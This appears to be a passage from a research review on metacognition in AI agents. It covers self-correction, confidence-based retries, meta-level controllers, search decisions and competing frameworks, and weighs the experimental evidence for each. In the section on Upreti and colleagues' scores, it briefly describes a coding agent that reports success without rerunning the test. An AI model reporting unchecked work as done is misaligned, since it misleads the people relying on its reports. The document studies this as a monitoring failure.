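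The evidence for that interpretation is incomplete. The scores were supplied to the models, so the second condition tests whether a model uses outside information about its ability rather than its own monitoring. A score for a whole subject is also a poor guide to a single question, because a model that gets 45% of geometry problems right still has to work out which ones it can solve. The instruction also reduced failures by about nine points, so part of the problem may have been that models did not know they were supposed to hand tasks over.

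Much of the drop to 14.3% comes from the scoring, which never counts a handover as a failure. A program that handed over every part in a weak area would reach 0% even if the scores used to identify weak areas were meaningless. The success rate of the model and its helper together is more informative. When the helper was right 50.2% of the time, success rose from 37.3% to 47.5%. With a helper that was right 80% of the time, the gain would be 25.1 percentage points.

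The outside constraint helps, but by less than the fall in confident failures suggests. In 38.7% of handovers, the model would have succeeded alone. The helper was also right more often than the models, so random handovers would probably have raised success somewhat too. Wang also gave the tasks to 20 people, who had no confident failures, but they scored near the maximum on the underlying questions and so had few weaknesses to manage.

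### The self-correction dispute

When an agent hands over a task, it brings in someone else's ability. In 2023, two methods raised hopes that a model could improve by reviewing its own work. In Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023), a model criticises its answer and rewrites it, over several rounds if necessary. In Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023), an agent reflects on its failed attempts in notes to itself.

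*From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) summarises the criticism that followed. Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models often could not correct their reasoning without an outside signal, and sometimes did worse after trying. In the same year, Tyen and colleagues found that the main difficulty was locating the mistake, and that models were better at correcting an error when told where it was.

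Outside feedback can explain some of the early gains. A Reflexion agent may learn from its environment that an attempt has failed, which helps even without reflection. If each attempt at a problem had a 60% chance of success, an agent that learned when it had failed and tried once more would succeed 84% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6). A reflective agent would have to beat 84% to show that its reflections help. Comparing it with a single attempt would wrongly attribute the 24-point gain from retrying to reflection.

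Extra computation is another explanation, since a model that criticises and rewrites its answer may produce five or ten times as much text. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) controlled for this by comparing each of seven methods with *self-consistency* using the same number of tokens. In self-consistency, a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is selected.

Across two models and two benchmarks, none of the seven methods beat self-consistency, and in six comparisons the method did significantly worse. The methods that made a model assess or rewrite its own output did worse than self-consistency in all 12 of their comparisons. The methods without self-assessment did about as well as self-consistency.

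This is the clearest negative result on self-correction, but it covers only models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at finding their own errors. Voting also requires short answers that a program can compare, so it does not work for a long proof or a piece of software.

Models trained to reason have changed the dispute because they can check and revise their work within a single answer, but this doesn't necessarily make them better at deciding which answers to trust. In Cacioli's battery, the reasoning version of Qwen 80B had a withdrawal gap of 1.5 points, compared with 29.5 for the ordinary version. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 withdrew almost all its answers, while the ordinary V3.2 kept 97.8% of its answers on the calibration task. Extra reasoning seems to have made one model less selective and the other far too cautious, although the versions may also differ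 in other ways.

### Retrying when confidence is low

A system can use a model's confidence to decide which questions to attempt again, instead of reviewing every answer. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models to rate their confidence before and after solving a problem. The ratings were related to accuracy, but the models did not consistently reason for longer when they were less confident.

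Cao and colleagues then built a controller for Claude Sonnet 4.6. After each attempt, a small classifier uses both ratings to decide whether to accept the answer or try again. For each new attempt, the controller gives the model its earlier answers and its reasons for doubting them, but not its earlier reasoning, which might lead it to repeat a mistake. If there are several attempts, a final step picks one without access to the confidence ratings. The ratings varied much less between attempts at the same problem than between problems, so they were little help in choosing among attempts.

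The table gives the results on 1,859 questions about science, programming and images.

| Method | Accuracy | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | $0.29 |
| Self-Refine | 52.4% | $0.45 |
| Forced longer reasoning | 51.5% | $0.67 |
| Four attempts, a reward model picks | 49.8% | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, a language model picks | 53.7% | $1.42 |
| Controller | 56.9% | $0.78 |

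The controller was more accurate than always making four attempts, at about half the cost. Self-Refine also improved on a single attempt here without outside feedback, so the negative result for small models may not apply to stronger ones. But the table doesn't include a simple vote among repeated answers, which beat self-correction in *Sample More, Reflect Less*.

The evidence that the confidence ratings caused the controller's success is weaker. In a separate test on 100 questions, the full controller got 47.0% right, while a version that decided at random when to retry, with the same average number of attempts, got 45.7%. The margin of error on the controller's score was about ten points, so the test was far too small to detect a 1.3-point difference.

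In the main test, accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on questions where the model had low confidence in its first answer, and fell from 67% to 64% where its confidence was high. This supports retrying mainly when confidence is low, although questions that a model usually gets wrong have more room for improvement under any method. The approach may also suit few models, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of the nine to pass every check of whether its ratings were accurate enough to guide retries.

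### A controller with the same workers and budget

In longer tasks, an agent has to decide whether to try again and also which earlier work to trust and build on. *Thinking Before Thinking* (September 2026), by researchers at Meta, tests whether controlling these decisions more carefully improves the result.

The Meta-Reasoning Agent consists of a controller that assigns work to "workers", which are either single calls to a language model or coding agents. In each cycle, the controller updates a short account of progress, proposes next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget, and sends out the chosen work with any earlier results the workers need. In a mathematical proof, for example, it might note that one lemma is unverified and assign a worker to check only that lemma.

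The researchers compared it with a Direct Control Agent, which has the same workers and can take the same kinds of action. This agent chooses each action in a single step, after reading the full history of the run. Both agents could make up to 100 calls to the language model for the three reasoning benchmarks and 1,200 for ProgramBench, where the agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. These limits included the controller's own calls.

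The table shows how many percentage points the Meta-Reasoning Agent gained over direct control.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | +8.6 | +1.3 | +2.2 |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | +6.7 | +3.4 | +2.5 |
| Long reasoning problems | +9.2 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| ProgramBench | +1.8 | +7.8 | +1.9 |

All 12 differences favour the more elaborate controller, which would be unlikely if it had no effect, but some are tiny. A gain of 2.5 points on the visual puzzles is three puzzles out of 120, and a gain of 0.4 points on the long reasoning problems is about two problems out of 507.

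The apparent benefit of the four stages depends on the baseline. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored 71.5% and OpenAI's coding agent Codex scored 58.0%, a gap of 13.5 points. But direct control scored 63.7% without the four stages, so they don't explain 5.7 points of that gap.

### Equal allowances and unequal use

With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, direct control and the Meta-Reasoning Agent were each allowed 1,200 calls, but direct control stopped after about 216 (18%), while the Meta-Reasoning Agent used nearly all of them. When limited to 400 calls, the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored 64.1%, about the same as direct control, so its advantage appeared only when it used far more calls.

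One could reply that knowing when to continue is part of metacognition, and that an agent that stops with most of its budget unused has misjudged the value of further work. The results with Opus 4.8 give this some support. Direct control used 376 calls at the smallest allowance and 768 at the largest, but its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%, so extra calls alone did not help it much. A stronger test would make direct control use its whole allowance, for example by running it several times and picking the best result.

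The extra stages could lower scores at small budgets. With Opus 4.8 and a budget of 400 calls, the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored 56.6%, about six points below direct control. It also did worse on chess problems, where an early look at the runs suggested that repeated checking had led it to abandon correct answers.

### What the comparison says about a separate level

These results seem to favour a separate meta-level over the single process that Laird and his co-authors defend. Judging the state of a long run is a complicated task, and the controller does better when it has its own notes and stages and a short account of progress. Decisions under direct control relied on a history that exceeded a million characters in the longest runs, and models are known to have trouble finding relevant information in such long texts.

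But both agents have a controller above a set of workers, so the experiment compares a brief controller with an elaborate one. It includes no agent that works on the task and reflects on it in one continuous process. The same language model also serves as both controller and worker in each system. A supporter of the single-process view could argue that one reasoning mechanism handles both the task and the reflection, and that the improvement comes from giving it better information about itself.

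The experiment also changed several things at once. The Meta-Reasoning Agent has four stages, a compact account of progress and access to stored notes, while direct control has none of these in the same form. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell which changes mattered. If the compact account produced most of the gain, a designer could add it to a single-process agent and leave out the stages. The researchers matched the number of calls, but calls can differ greatly in length, and they draw no conclusions about performance at equal cost.

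More direct evidence on separation comes from comparing the workers' confidence in their own answers with the controller's verdicts on the same answers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on the mathematical proofs, worker confidence was barely better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55, while the controller's verdicts reached 0.88. So a model may judge a proof better when reading it afresh than when it has just written it. The difference was smaller for the other two models, and almost absent for GPT-5.5 on the long reasoning problems.

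The Meta-Reasoning Agent produced at least one right answer in more runs, which accounts for much of its success. Better judgement did not always lead to a better final choice. With GPT-5.5 on the visual puzzles, the agent's choice among its final candidates beat a random pick by 11 points, compared with 3 for direct control. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the long reasoning problems, direct control chose slightly better.

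### Judging difficulty before acting

Much of the effort that agents waste goes to easy tasks. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* describes an agent that re-reads a whole website project before replacing one icon. The paper proposes E3 ("estimate, execute, expand"), a method in which the agent first estimates how much of a project a task involves, then tries the smallest change that might work, and looks further only if a check fails.

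The main test used 121 simulated edits and no language model. It measured resource use by combining time, tokens, tool calls and files read. E3 completed every task and used 85% less than a policy of reading everything first. That policy is deliberately wasteful, so a better comparison is with a method that searches for the relevant files and follows the links between them. This method also completed every task, and E3 used 16% less than it did. On the simplest tasks E3 used 45% less, but on the hardest ones it used more because it started too small and had to try again.

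When the researchers removed E3's initial estimate, it still completed every task, but at 20% higher cost. Without the option to expand, it failed on the 18 tasks that looked simple but had a hidden complication. The check after each attempt is therefore more important for reliability than the estimate. When the researchers reworded the instructions so that the estimator's keywords no longer matched, its accuracy fell from 85% to 67%, but E3 still completed every task and the cost rose by only 9%.

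The savings were much smaller with a real language model. The researchers had GPT-4o, an older model, make five edits to a real software library, running each edit three times under each of three sets of instructions. With E3, it used 4% fewer tokens than with ordinary step-by-step instructions and 18% fewer than when told to be thorough. Nearly all the saving over ordinary instructions came from one task, and on another task E3 used more tokens than either alternative. The success rate was 93% with E3, 100% with ordinary instructions and 80% with the thorough ones, but two of the four failures were due to the provider's usage limits. Each set of instructions had only 15 runs, so these differences are weak evidence of which is most reliable.

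Both tests gave the agent an objective check on whether its edit worked. Without one, an agent would have no reliable signal that it should expand, so it might not correct a wrong first estimate.

### Searching only when knowledge is unreliable

An agent that answers questions has to decide when to look something up. If training rewards only the final answer, a lucky guess without a search gets the same reward as an answer the agent knew, and a useful search gets no reward if the agent later makes an unrelated mistake. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (Sun, Wu and Mao, 2026) therefore adds a reward for each decision to search or continue.

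They first used 50,000 examples to estimate how often a model's intermediate conclusions were right at each level of uncertainty. Uncertainty here is the average of −ln(p) over the words of a conclusion, where p is the probability the model gave each word. This gives each level of uncertainty an estimated reliability, R, between 0 and 1.

During training, the two kinds of decision earn different scores:

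score for continuing without a search = R − average reference level

score for searching = R with the search results − R without them

As an invented example, suppose the reference level is 0.6. If the model's reliability is 0.8, continuing earns 0.2, while a search that raises reliability to 0.82 earns only 0.02. If reliability is 0.3, continuing loses 0.3, while a search that raises it to 0.7 earns 0.4. The model therefore learns to search when its knowledge is weak and the results are likely to help. This resembles the value of computation, although the formula subtracts no direct penalty for searching.

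Sun and colleagues compared their method with HiPRAG, the strongest earlier one they tested, using Qwen2.5-7B for both.

| | HiPRAG | Reliability-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on seven datasets | 67.2% | 69.3% |
| Searches per question | 1.76 | 1.64 |
| Searches on questions that need one fact | 1.51 | 1.19 |
| Searches on questions that need several linked facts | 2.09 | 2.23 |

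The trained model made about 21% fewer searches on the simpler questions and 7% more on those that need several facts. In one example, the models had to name the father of a song's performer. The trained model searched for the performer, then for his father. The HiPRAG model ran one combined search and named the father of a different singer who appeared in the results.

The comparison is fairer than most because, in the controlled tests, the methods had the same training questions, number of training steps and search limits, although the new method took 14.6% longer per training step. The agent doesn't need to calculate reliability after training. The conversion from uncertainty to accuracy seems important. In tests on a smaller model, replacing it with raw confidence cut accuracy from 65.9% to 61.9%, close to the 61.2% the model reached without any reward for search decisions.

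There is some evidence of transfer, since the model trained on questions from two datasets and improved on all seven. However, the researchers had used three of the other five to measure how uncertainty relates to accuracy, so only two were completely new. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one of these, which has over 14,000 questions, and by 5.6 points on the other, which has only 125. All the datasets contain factual questions that the model answers from the same copy of Wikipedia, so transfer to other kinds of work remains untested.

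### Autonomy, adaptability or accuracy

The table compares the main tests on the points that most affect how far their results can be trusted.

| Study | Equal computation? | Source of feedback | New tasks | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | No, a helper does extra work | Scores from earlier tests | New tasks in known subject areas | The same models without enforced handovers |
| *Sample More, Reflect Less* | Yes, in tokens | The model's own assessment | Two benchmarks | Voting between repeated answers |
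| Cao and colleagues | No, but costs are reported | The model's own confidence | Three benchmarks, one model | Five other methods |
| *Thinking Before Thinking* | Equal allowance, unequal use | Running the program, on ProgramBench only | Four benchmarks, three models | A simpler controller |
| *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* | No, lower cost is the aim | Objective checks | Reworded instructions | A strong search method, in simulation |
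| Sun and colleagues | Nearly, in training | Graded answers in training, then search results | Two new datasets | The strongest earlier method |

Wang's results bear most directly on autonomy, because they show when an agent works alone and when it hands a task over. The condition that worked best made agents more reliable by reducing their autonomy. ProgramBench provides the best evidence for greater autonomy, since agents work through long tasks with no one to correct them. However, its score is the average share of tests that the rebuilt programs pass, which can rise without agents finishing more programs.

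Adaptability has less support here than in the older experiments with changing rewards. None of these studies changed the rules partway through a task and measured recovery. E3 comes closest, because it widens its search when a task turns out to be harder than it looked, but the task stays the same. The gains on new question datasets are evidence of transfer, which doesn't require an agent to adjust as it works.

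The remaining results mainly concern accuracy and resource use. The battery measures whether a model's decisions follow its accuracy, but not whether those decisions make an agent more useful. Cao and colleagues' controller and the reliability-based search method improve answers to fixed sets of questions, and the comparison of self-correction with voting tests only whether the answers are right.

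## Attempts at a common framework

The results of these experiments are difficult to combine because researchers use different terms, build different kinds of agent, pursue different aims and measure success differently. A common framework could unify any one of these without unifying the others. Two teams could agree to call an agent's record of its reasoning a "trace" and still disagree about whether a separate module should read it. Two agents with the same modules could be built for different aims, such as saving time or surviving an attack. Two teams with the same design and aim could still get results that can't be compared if one counts finished tasks and the other measures how well confidence matches accuracy.

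### A metamodel and two ontologies

Several attempts have focused on vocabulary. In 2014, Manuel Caro and colleagues published MISM, a *metamodel* of metacognition. A metamodel specifies which kinds of parts a design can contain and how they can connect. MISM separates an object level from a meta-level, and one of its parts is a "ReasoningTrace". According to Nolte and colleagues, its developers compared it with architectures they had not used to design it. This is a stricter test than describing the systems MISM was based on. It shows that MISM's terms fit other architectures, but those architectures may still work differently.

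Designers have built systems from metamodels of this kind. *Development of cognitive models for the metacognitive architecture CARINA* describes CARINA as derived from MISM. A doctoral thesis, *Metamodel for personalized adaptation of pedagogical strategies using metacognition*, builds a related metamodel from 40 models of metacognition and 45 of tutoring systems. The metamodel comes with a visual language of about 20 tools for diagramming the monitoring and control in a tutoring program. One result was FUNPRO, the tutor that recommended valid study materials more often when it kept a record of its memory events.

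However, a designer using a metamodel still has to supply the algorithms. Nolte and colleagues learned that CARINA can analyse its reasoning trace to explain an anomaly, but found almost no information on how it does so. Another team could use the same terms for a program that diagnoses failures quite differently. MISM doesn't seem to have standardised the vocabulary either. Eight years later, *A Validated Ontology for Metareasoning in Intelligent Systems* (Caro, Cox and Toscano-Miranda, 2022) reported that researchers were still building similar models with ambiguous terms and sometimes contradictory descriptions.

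Their remedy was IM-Onto, an *ontology*. In computer science, this is a formal list of a field's concepts and the relations between them, which a program can use to draw conclusions. IM-Onto covers seven problems, including how to divide thinking time between tasks, when to stop reasoning, how to detect failed reasoning and how a system can explain itself. It thus includes both the stopping problems of decision theory and the diagnosis of failures in systems such as Meta-AQUA. In one example, a shipping company has only a third of the usual time to plan routes to three cities, and has three anytime algorithms that can do it. The meta-level looks up how well each algorithm usually does in that time and runs the one with the best expected performance.

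IM-Onto still favours one kind of architecture. Its basic concepts include a meta-level with its own "metareasoner", so a designer whose agent has a single reasoner would have to describe that reasoner as two.

CRAM's ontology, MOI, focuses on the record an agent keeps of its own processing. In *Towards an Ontology for Robot Introspection and Metacognition*, Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2023) started with nine questions that a user should be able to answer from such a record, including how events cause one another, what information an agent has at a given time and how its thoughts relate to its physical actions. MOI also records which conclusions came from which premises. If a premise turns out to be wrong, a query can return every conclusion that depended on it. The laundry robot would need this information when the forecast changes from sun to rain.

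In MOI, one event directly causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. This definition works well for a simple chain of events but can miss causes when a system has backups. If either of two monitors would have stopped a faulty plan on its own, neither counts as the cause, because the other would still have stopped the plan.

The developers tested MOI by running queries on example data. They left its use in CRAM to future work, so its value to a working robot is unknown. MOI also doesn't yet represent whether information is correct or what an agent believes, wants and intends. It includes no routines for acting on the record, so it could help an agent find the conclusions that rested on the old forecast, but something else would have to revise them.

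### The 2018 extension of the Common Model

Kralik and colleagues tried to reach agreement on the parts of an architecture. Their 2018 proposal came from a group that included developers of Sigma, FORR and TalaMind. They divide an agent's processes into perception, decision and action. A process is metacognitive if, and only if, it receives information from a process of the same type or sends information to one. For decisions, this gives three categories:

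- *Category 1* processes receive information from other decision processes and send their output back to them. One example is a brain region that estimates how reliable a person's habits and deliberate plans are, and favours the more reliable of the two.
- *Category 2* processes use information from other decision processes to choose actions themselves. People do this when they use their understanding of their own decisions to predict how others will behave.
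- *Category 3* processes take information from perception and use it to influence other decisions, for instance by supplying the context of a task.

Only Category 1 has both monitoring and control in Nelson and Narens's sense. A Category 2 process has information about other decisions but doesn't regulate them, while a Category 3 process influences them without information about how they are going. The definition is also so broad that a route planner that passes its route to a program for setting a robot's speed would count as metacognitive, because both programs make decisions.

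The proposal lists monitoring, evaluation, planning, mental simulation and control as components of Category 1, and describes their functions more than how to program them. It allows designers to add separate modules or reuse the ordinary reasoning process, so it does not settle the main architectural dispute. Laird and his co-authors took a side in 2025 by proposing to handle metacognition within the Common Model's existing modules.

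In *Metacognitive Modeling*, Conway-Smith and West propose using the Common Model to settle the vocabulary too. They would first define the basic units of cognition, then define how those units act on themselves. This would make the terms precise, but researchers could apply them to a language model only after finding equivalents for those units inside the network.

### Monitor-Generate-Verify

Oh and Gobet's framework, Monitor-Generate-Verify, applies psychological theories of metacognition to language models. Many current methods have a model write an answer and then check or revise it, without assessing the task beforehand. Oh and Gobet cite Luo and colleagues (2025), who found that models seldom recover from a poor start and lose nearly 20% of their performance as a result. Monitor-Generate-Verify adds a stage before the model starts writing, in which the system judges how difficult the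 task is, recalls relevant knowledge and picks a strategy. After each attempt, it evaluates the result and updates what it knows about its strategies.

Writing a theory as an algorithm makes it easier to criticise. Nelson and Narens's student, for example, decides how well to learn each item before an exam. Oh and Gobet express that target as

study target = desired performance × (1 + allowance for forgetting)

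A hypothetical student who wants to recall 80% of the items and sets an allowance of 0.1 should study until they can recall 88%. With an allowance of 0.3, the target would be 104%, so a program would need an upper limit or another measure of learning. This problem is easy to miss in the original verbal theory.

The formalisation also shows that Flavell's account would need to include a memory of earlier cycles before a system could sensibly give up. The system could then stop when its strategies kept failing, it had spent too much effort, another goal had become more important, or the results showed that the original goal was out of reach.

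Oh and Gobet report no experiments and don't argue that an agent organised this way would make the best use of its resources. They contrast their method with resource-rational analysis, which derives what counts as good monitoring from the benefits of thinking and the resources it uses.

Callaway and colleagues used that approach in 2024 to model how people search their memory. In their model, a person gathers evidence during the search and repeatedly decides whether to continue. The feeling of knowing an answer is useful because it helps people continue searches that are likely to succeed and stop those that aren't. The approach gives control a single aim, which the metamodels, ontologies and lists of components do not provide, but it leaves out some of the psychological detail that Monitor-Generate-Verify preserves.

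### Five scores for one run

In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti and colleagues try to unify measurement by proposing five scores between 0 and 1, which an experimenter calculates from the sequence of actions and observations in an agent's run. For each score, the experimenter changes one aspect of a task and compares the agent's behaviour with and without the change.

| Score | What it measures | Example of a change |
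|---|---|---|
| Context sensitivity | Whether the agent responds to relevant context and ignores the rest | Edit relevant and irrelevant details |
| Temporal continuity | Whether it keeps a consistent picture of events over time | Insert facts that contradict later information |
| Multimodal coordination | Whether it combines tools and kinds of input | Remove tools or inputs |
| Adaptive interaction | Whether it revises its strategy after feedback | Put different kinds of error into tool results |
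| Metacognitive monitoring | Whether it monitors and regulates the whole run | Set unsolvable tasks or vary the difficulty |

Upreti and colleagues expect that agents with the same success rate can have different scores, and that these differences will predict how each agent fails in real use. They have not yet tested this, and their scores for typical agents are illustrative estimates.

The scores apply to any agent whose full run an experimenter can observe, so a researcher could in principle use them to compare a Soar agent with one built on a language model. But Upreti and colleagues write that satisfying the fifth criterion requires a meta-level above the agent's main loop. Since the score depends on behaviour, this requirement can only be a prediction about which designs will do well, and a single-process agent with a high score would disprove it. They do accept that a purely neural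 agent could in principle meet the criteria.

The boundaries between the scores are also debatable. Upreti and colleagues describe a coding agent that repairs a file, gets a different error, accidentally undoes part of its first repair and then reports success without running the test again. They attribute these mistakes to memory, planning and control flow, not to metacognitive monitoring. Yet an agent that reports success without checking has also failed to monitor its own work. Comparing agents on the fifth score alone would therefore miss behaviour that many theories treat as metacognitive.

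### One coding episode, four descriptions

A single episode can show how much the theories disagree. Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program that rejects valid logins. It attributes the fault to the line that compares the current time with the login's expiry time. It edits that line and runs a test, which fails. Two more edits to the line produce the same failure. The agent then stops editing the line, prints the two times and finds that they are in different time zones.

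A *separate-level theorist* would place the coding at the object level. On this view, a higher level predicted that each edit would make the test pass and detected that it had not. After three failures, the higher level inferred that the agent had probably misidentified the fault, and made the object level gather more information.

A *single-process theorist* would attribute both the coding and the change of approach to the same reasoner. The agent had the latest failure in working memory and could retrieve the earlier ones from episodic memory. When it had no promising edit left to try, the lack of a next step became a new problem, which it solved with its ordinary knowledge of debugging.

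A *decision theorist* would compare the value of another edit with the value of printing the times. Suppose the agent is initially 80% sure that the fault is in the line, and that each edit has a 50% chance of working if the fault is there. A repair earns 100 points, and each edit and test run deducts 5. Printing the times deducts 35 points and has a 50% chance of leading to a repair wherever the fault is, so it is worth 0.5 × 100 − 35 = 15 points. The table shows the value of each step as if it were the last.

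| Failed edits so far | Chance that the fault is in the line | Chance that the next edit works | Value of the next edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% | 35 |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 28 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 20 |
| 3 | 33% | 17% | 12 |

After three failures, another edit is worth less than 15 points, so the agent should take the closer look.

A researcher on learned metacognition would point out that nobody had to program this behaviour. In training, the network may have earned more reward when it changed its approach after repeated failures. It may have developed an internal signal that its current idea is wrong, or it may only have learned that a phrase such as "let me look at this differently" often follows a third failure.

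### Which descriptions predict different behaviour?

The four accounts can describe the same agent. A counter in a separate module and a rule in a single reasoner will behave identically if both have the same information and switch at the third failure. A decision theorist can also choose costs afterwards that make this switch look ideal. In these cases, the theorists have only translated one another's descriptions.

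The theories make different predictions once each specifies a mechanism and someone changes the conditions. If every edit and test run deducted 15 points instead of 5, the first three edits would be worth 25, 18 and 10 points. An agent that weighed these deductions would then switch after two failures, while one that used a fixed count would still switch after the third. Other changes can distinguish between other mechanisms.

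| Change to the episode | One mechanism | A rival mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs become more costly | An agent that weighs costs switches sooner | A fixed counter still waits for three failures |
| The agent loses its history of earlier edits | A monitor with its own record still switches | A reasoner that relied on the history may repeat an edit |
| A test run never finishes | A monitor that runs in parallel can interrupt | A monitor that waits for the result never starts |
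| Error messages have an unfamiliar format | A signal learned from familiar messages may fail | A counter of failed runs works as before |

These predictions follow from specific mechanisms, not from whole theories. A separate module can weigh drawbacks against benefits, as the Metacognitive Loop does, and a single-process agent can keep a protected copy of its history. An experiment could therefore show which mechanism an agent uses without showing that one school is right about metacognition in general.

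### Conflicts that remain

Some disagreements would remain even if all the designs were described in the same terms, including whether the meta-level can read long-term memory. Suppose the agent kept editing the same line because of a stored rule that login faults are usually in the comparison. A meta-level that can read stored rules could find and correct this one, whereas a Common Model agent would have to infer the problem from its own behaviour, as the refrigerator robot did. The two designs can therefore repair different faults.

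A common vocabulary can describe this difference but can't remove it. In MOI, an agent has a piece of information if it is in the agent's memory. MOI treats a whole neural network as memory, because nobody can trace a fact to a particular place in it. A language-model agent could read its own rules only if its designers kept them outside the network, for example in a file.

Designers also disagree about when an agent should monitor its reasoning. MIDCA alternates between reasoning about the task and reasoning about its own reasoning, while the layers of SALS can work at the same time. A 2013 design by Brody and colleagues, which Nolte and colleagues review, also monitors mental processes as they run. However, a parallel monitor uses computing power constantly and may react to an unfinished step that the agent was about to correct. A designer could avoid much of this conflict by running a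 simple timer in parallel and leaving diagnosis until the agent pauses.

The remaining disagreement is over whether an agent needs a model of itself. Nolte and colleagues hold that metacognition requires one, whereas a bounded-optimal agent needs one only if the best program for its machine includes one.

Upreti and colleagues make part of this dispute testable. They list seven parts of an agent's model of the world, including a self-model of the agent's abilities, the limits of its knowledge and its uncertainty. They predict that agents with explicit models that designers can maintain will score higher than agents with implicit, fragmented ones, even when both finish the same number of tasks. The prediction covers all seven parts together, so testing the self-model would require varying that part alone.

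### Do the theories answer different questions?

The theories are arguably mostly compatible because they address different questions. The dispute over whether metacognition is a separate level or part of a single process is about where an agent reasons about itself. Decision theory concerns how much the agent should think, and research on learned metacognition concerns how it acquires the ability. An engineer could train a network to produce a confidence signal, use the value of computation to decide when to act on that signal, and have either a separate module or the main reasoner diagnose any fault.

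Some of these combinations already exist. The Metacognitive Loop is a separate level that chooses repairs by expected utility, and De Sabbata and colleagues trained a neural network with a reward based on the value of computation. Researchers have also worked across the divisions. Caro and Madera-Doval wrote *The Double Metareasoning Cycle in the CARINA Metacognitive Architecture* (2019) with colleagues including Michael Cox, who worked on Meta-AQUA and MIDCA; Ron Sun, who developed CLARION; Darsana Josyula, who worked on the Metacognitive Loop; Catriona Kennedy; and the psychologist Rakefet Ackerman.

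This argument doesn't reconcile designs that use a separate level with those that use a single process, because they differ on where self-directed reasoning takes place. An agent can contain both, with a small outside monitor for emergencies and a general reasoner for everything else. But its designer must still decide which of them can overrule the other, and which can read or change the agent's stored knowledge.

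### Reasons to keep several theories

Different aims can make opposite behaviour desirable. CLARION's developers test whether it makes the same kinds of mistake as people, including overconfidence in wrong answers. Reproducing that overconfidence is a success for a model of the human mind but a fault in a coding agent. PRODIGY's developers dismiss any resemblance to human thought as coincidental and describe their goal as "reengineering cognition the way it ought to be". A framework must specify the purpose of control before it can be used to judge which of these systems works better.

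It may also be too early to choose one architecture. Without experiments comparing architectures, a standard adopted now would rest largely on its designers' preferences. It could also make alternatives harder to describe, as IM-Onto does for agents with one reasoner. Very general frameworks can accommodate more designs but, as Nolte and colleagues complain, they cover specific techniques superficially at best, so a design can fit the framework while its most important details remain unknown.

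If the field keeps several theories, teams that can't understand one another's work will continue to reinvent it. A shared format for records would reduce this duplication without requiring a shared design. MOI's developers built it with CRAM in mind but kept it independent of CRAM, so teams could use it whether their agents have a separate meta-level or a single reasoner. Two such teams could each publish what their agent did before and after a third failed test, and each could check whether the other's agent had detected the same thing.
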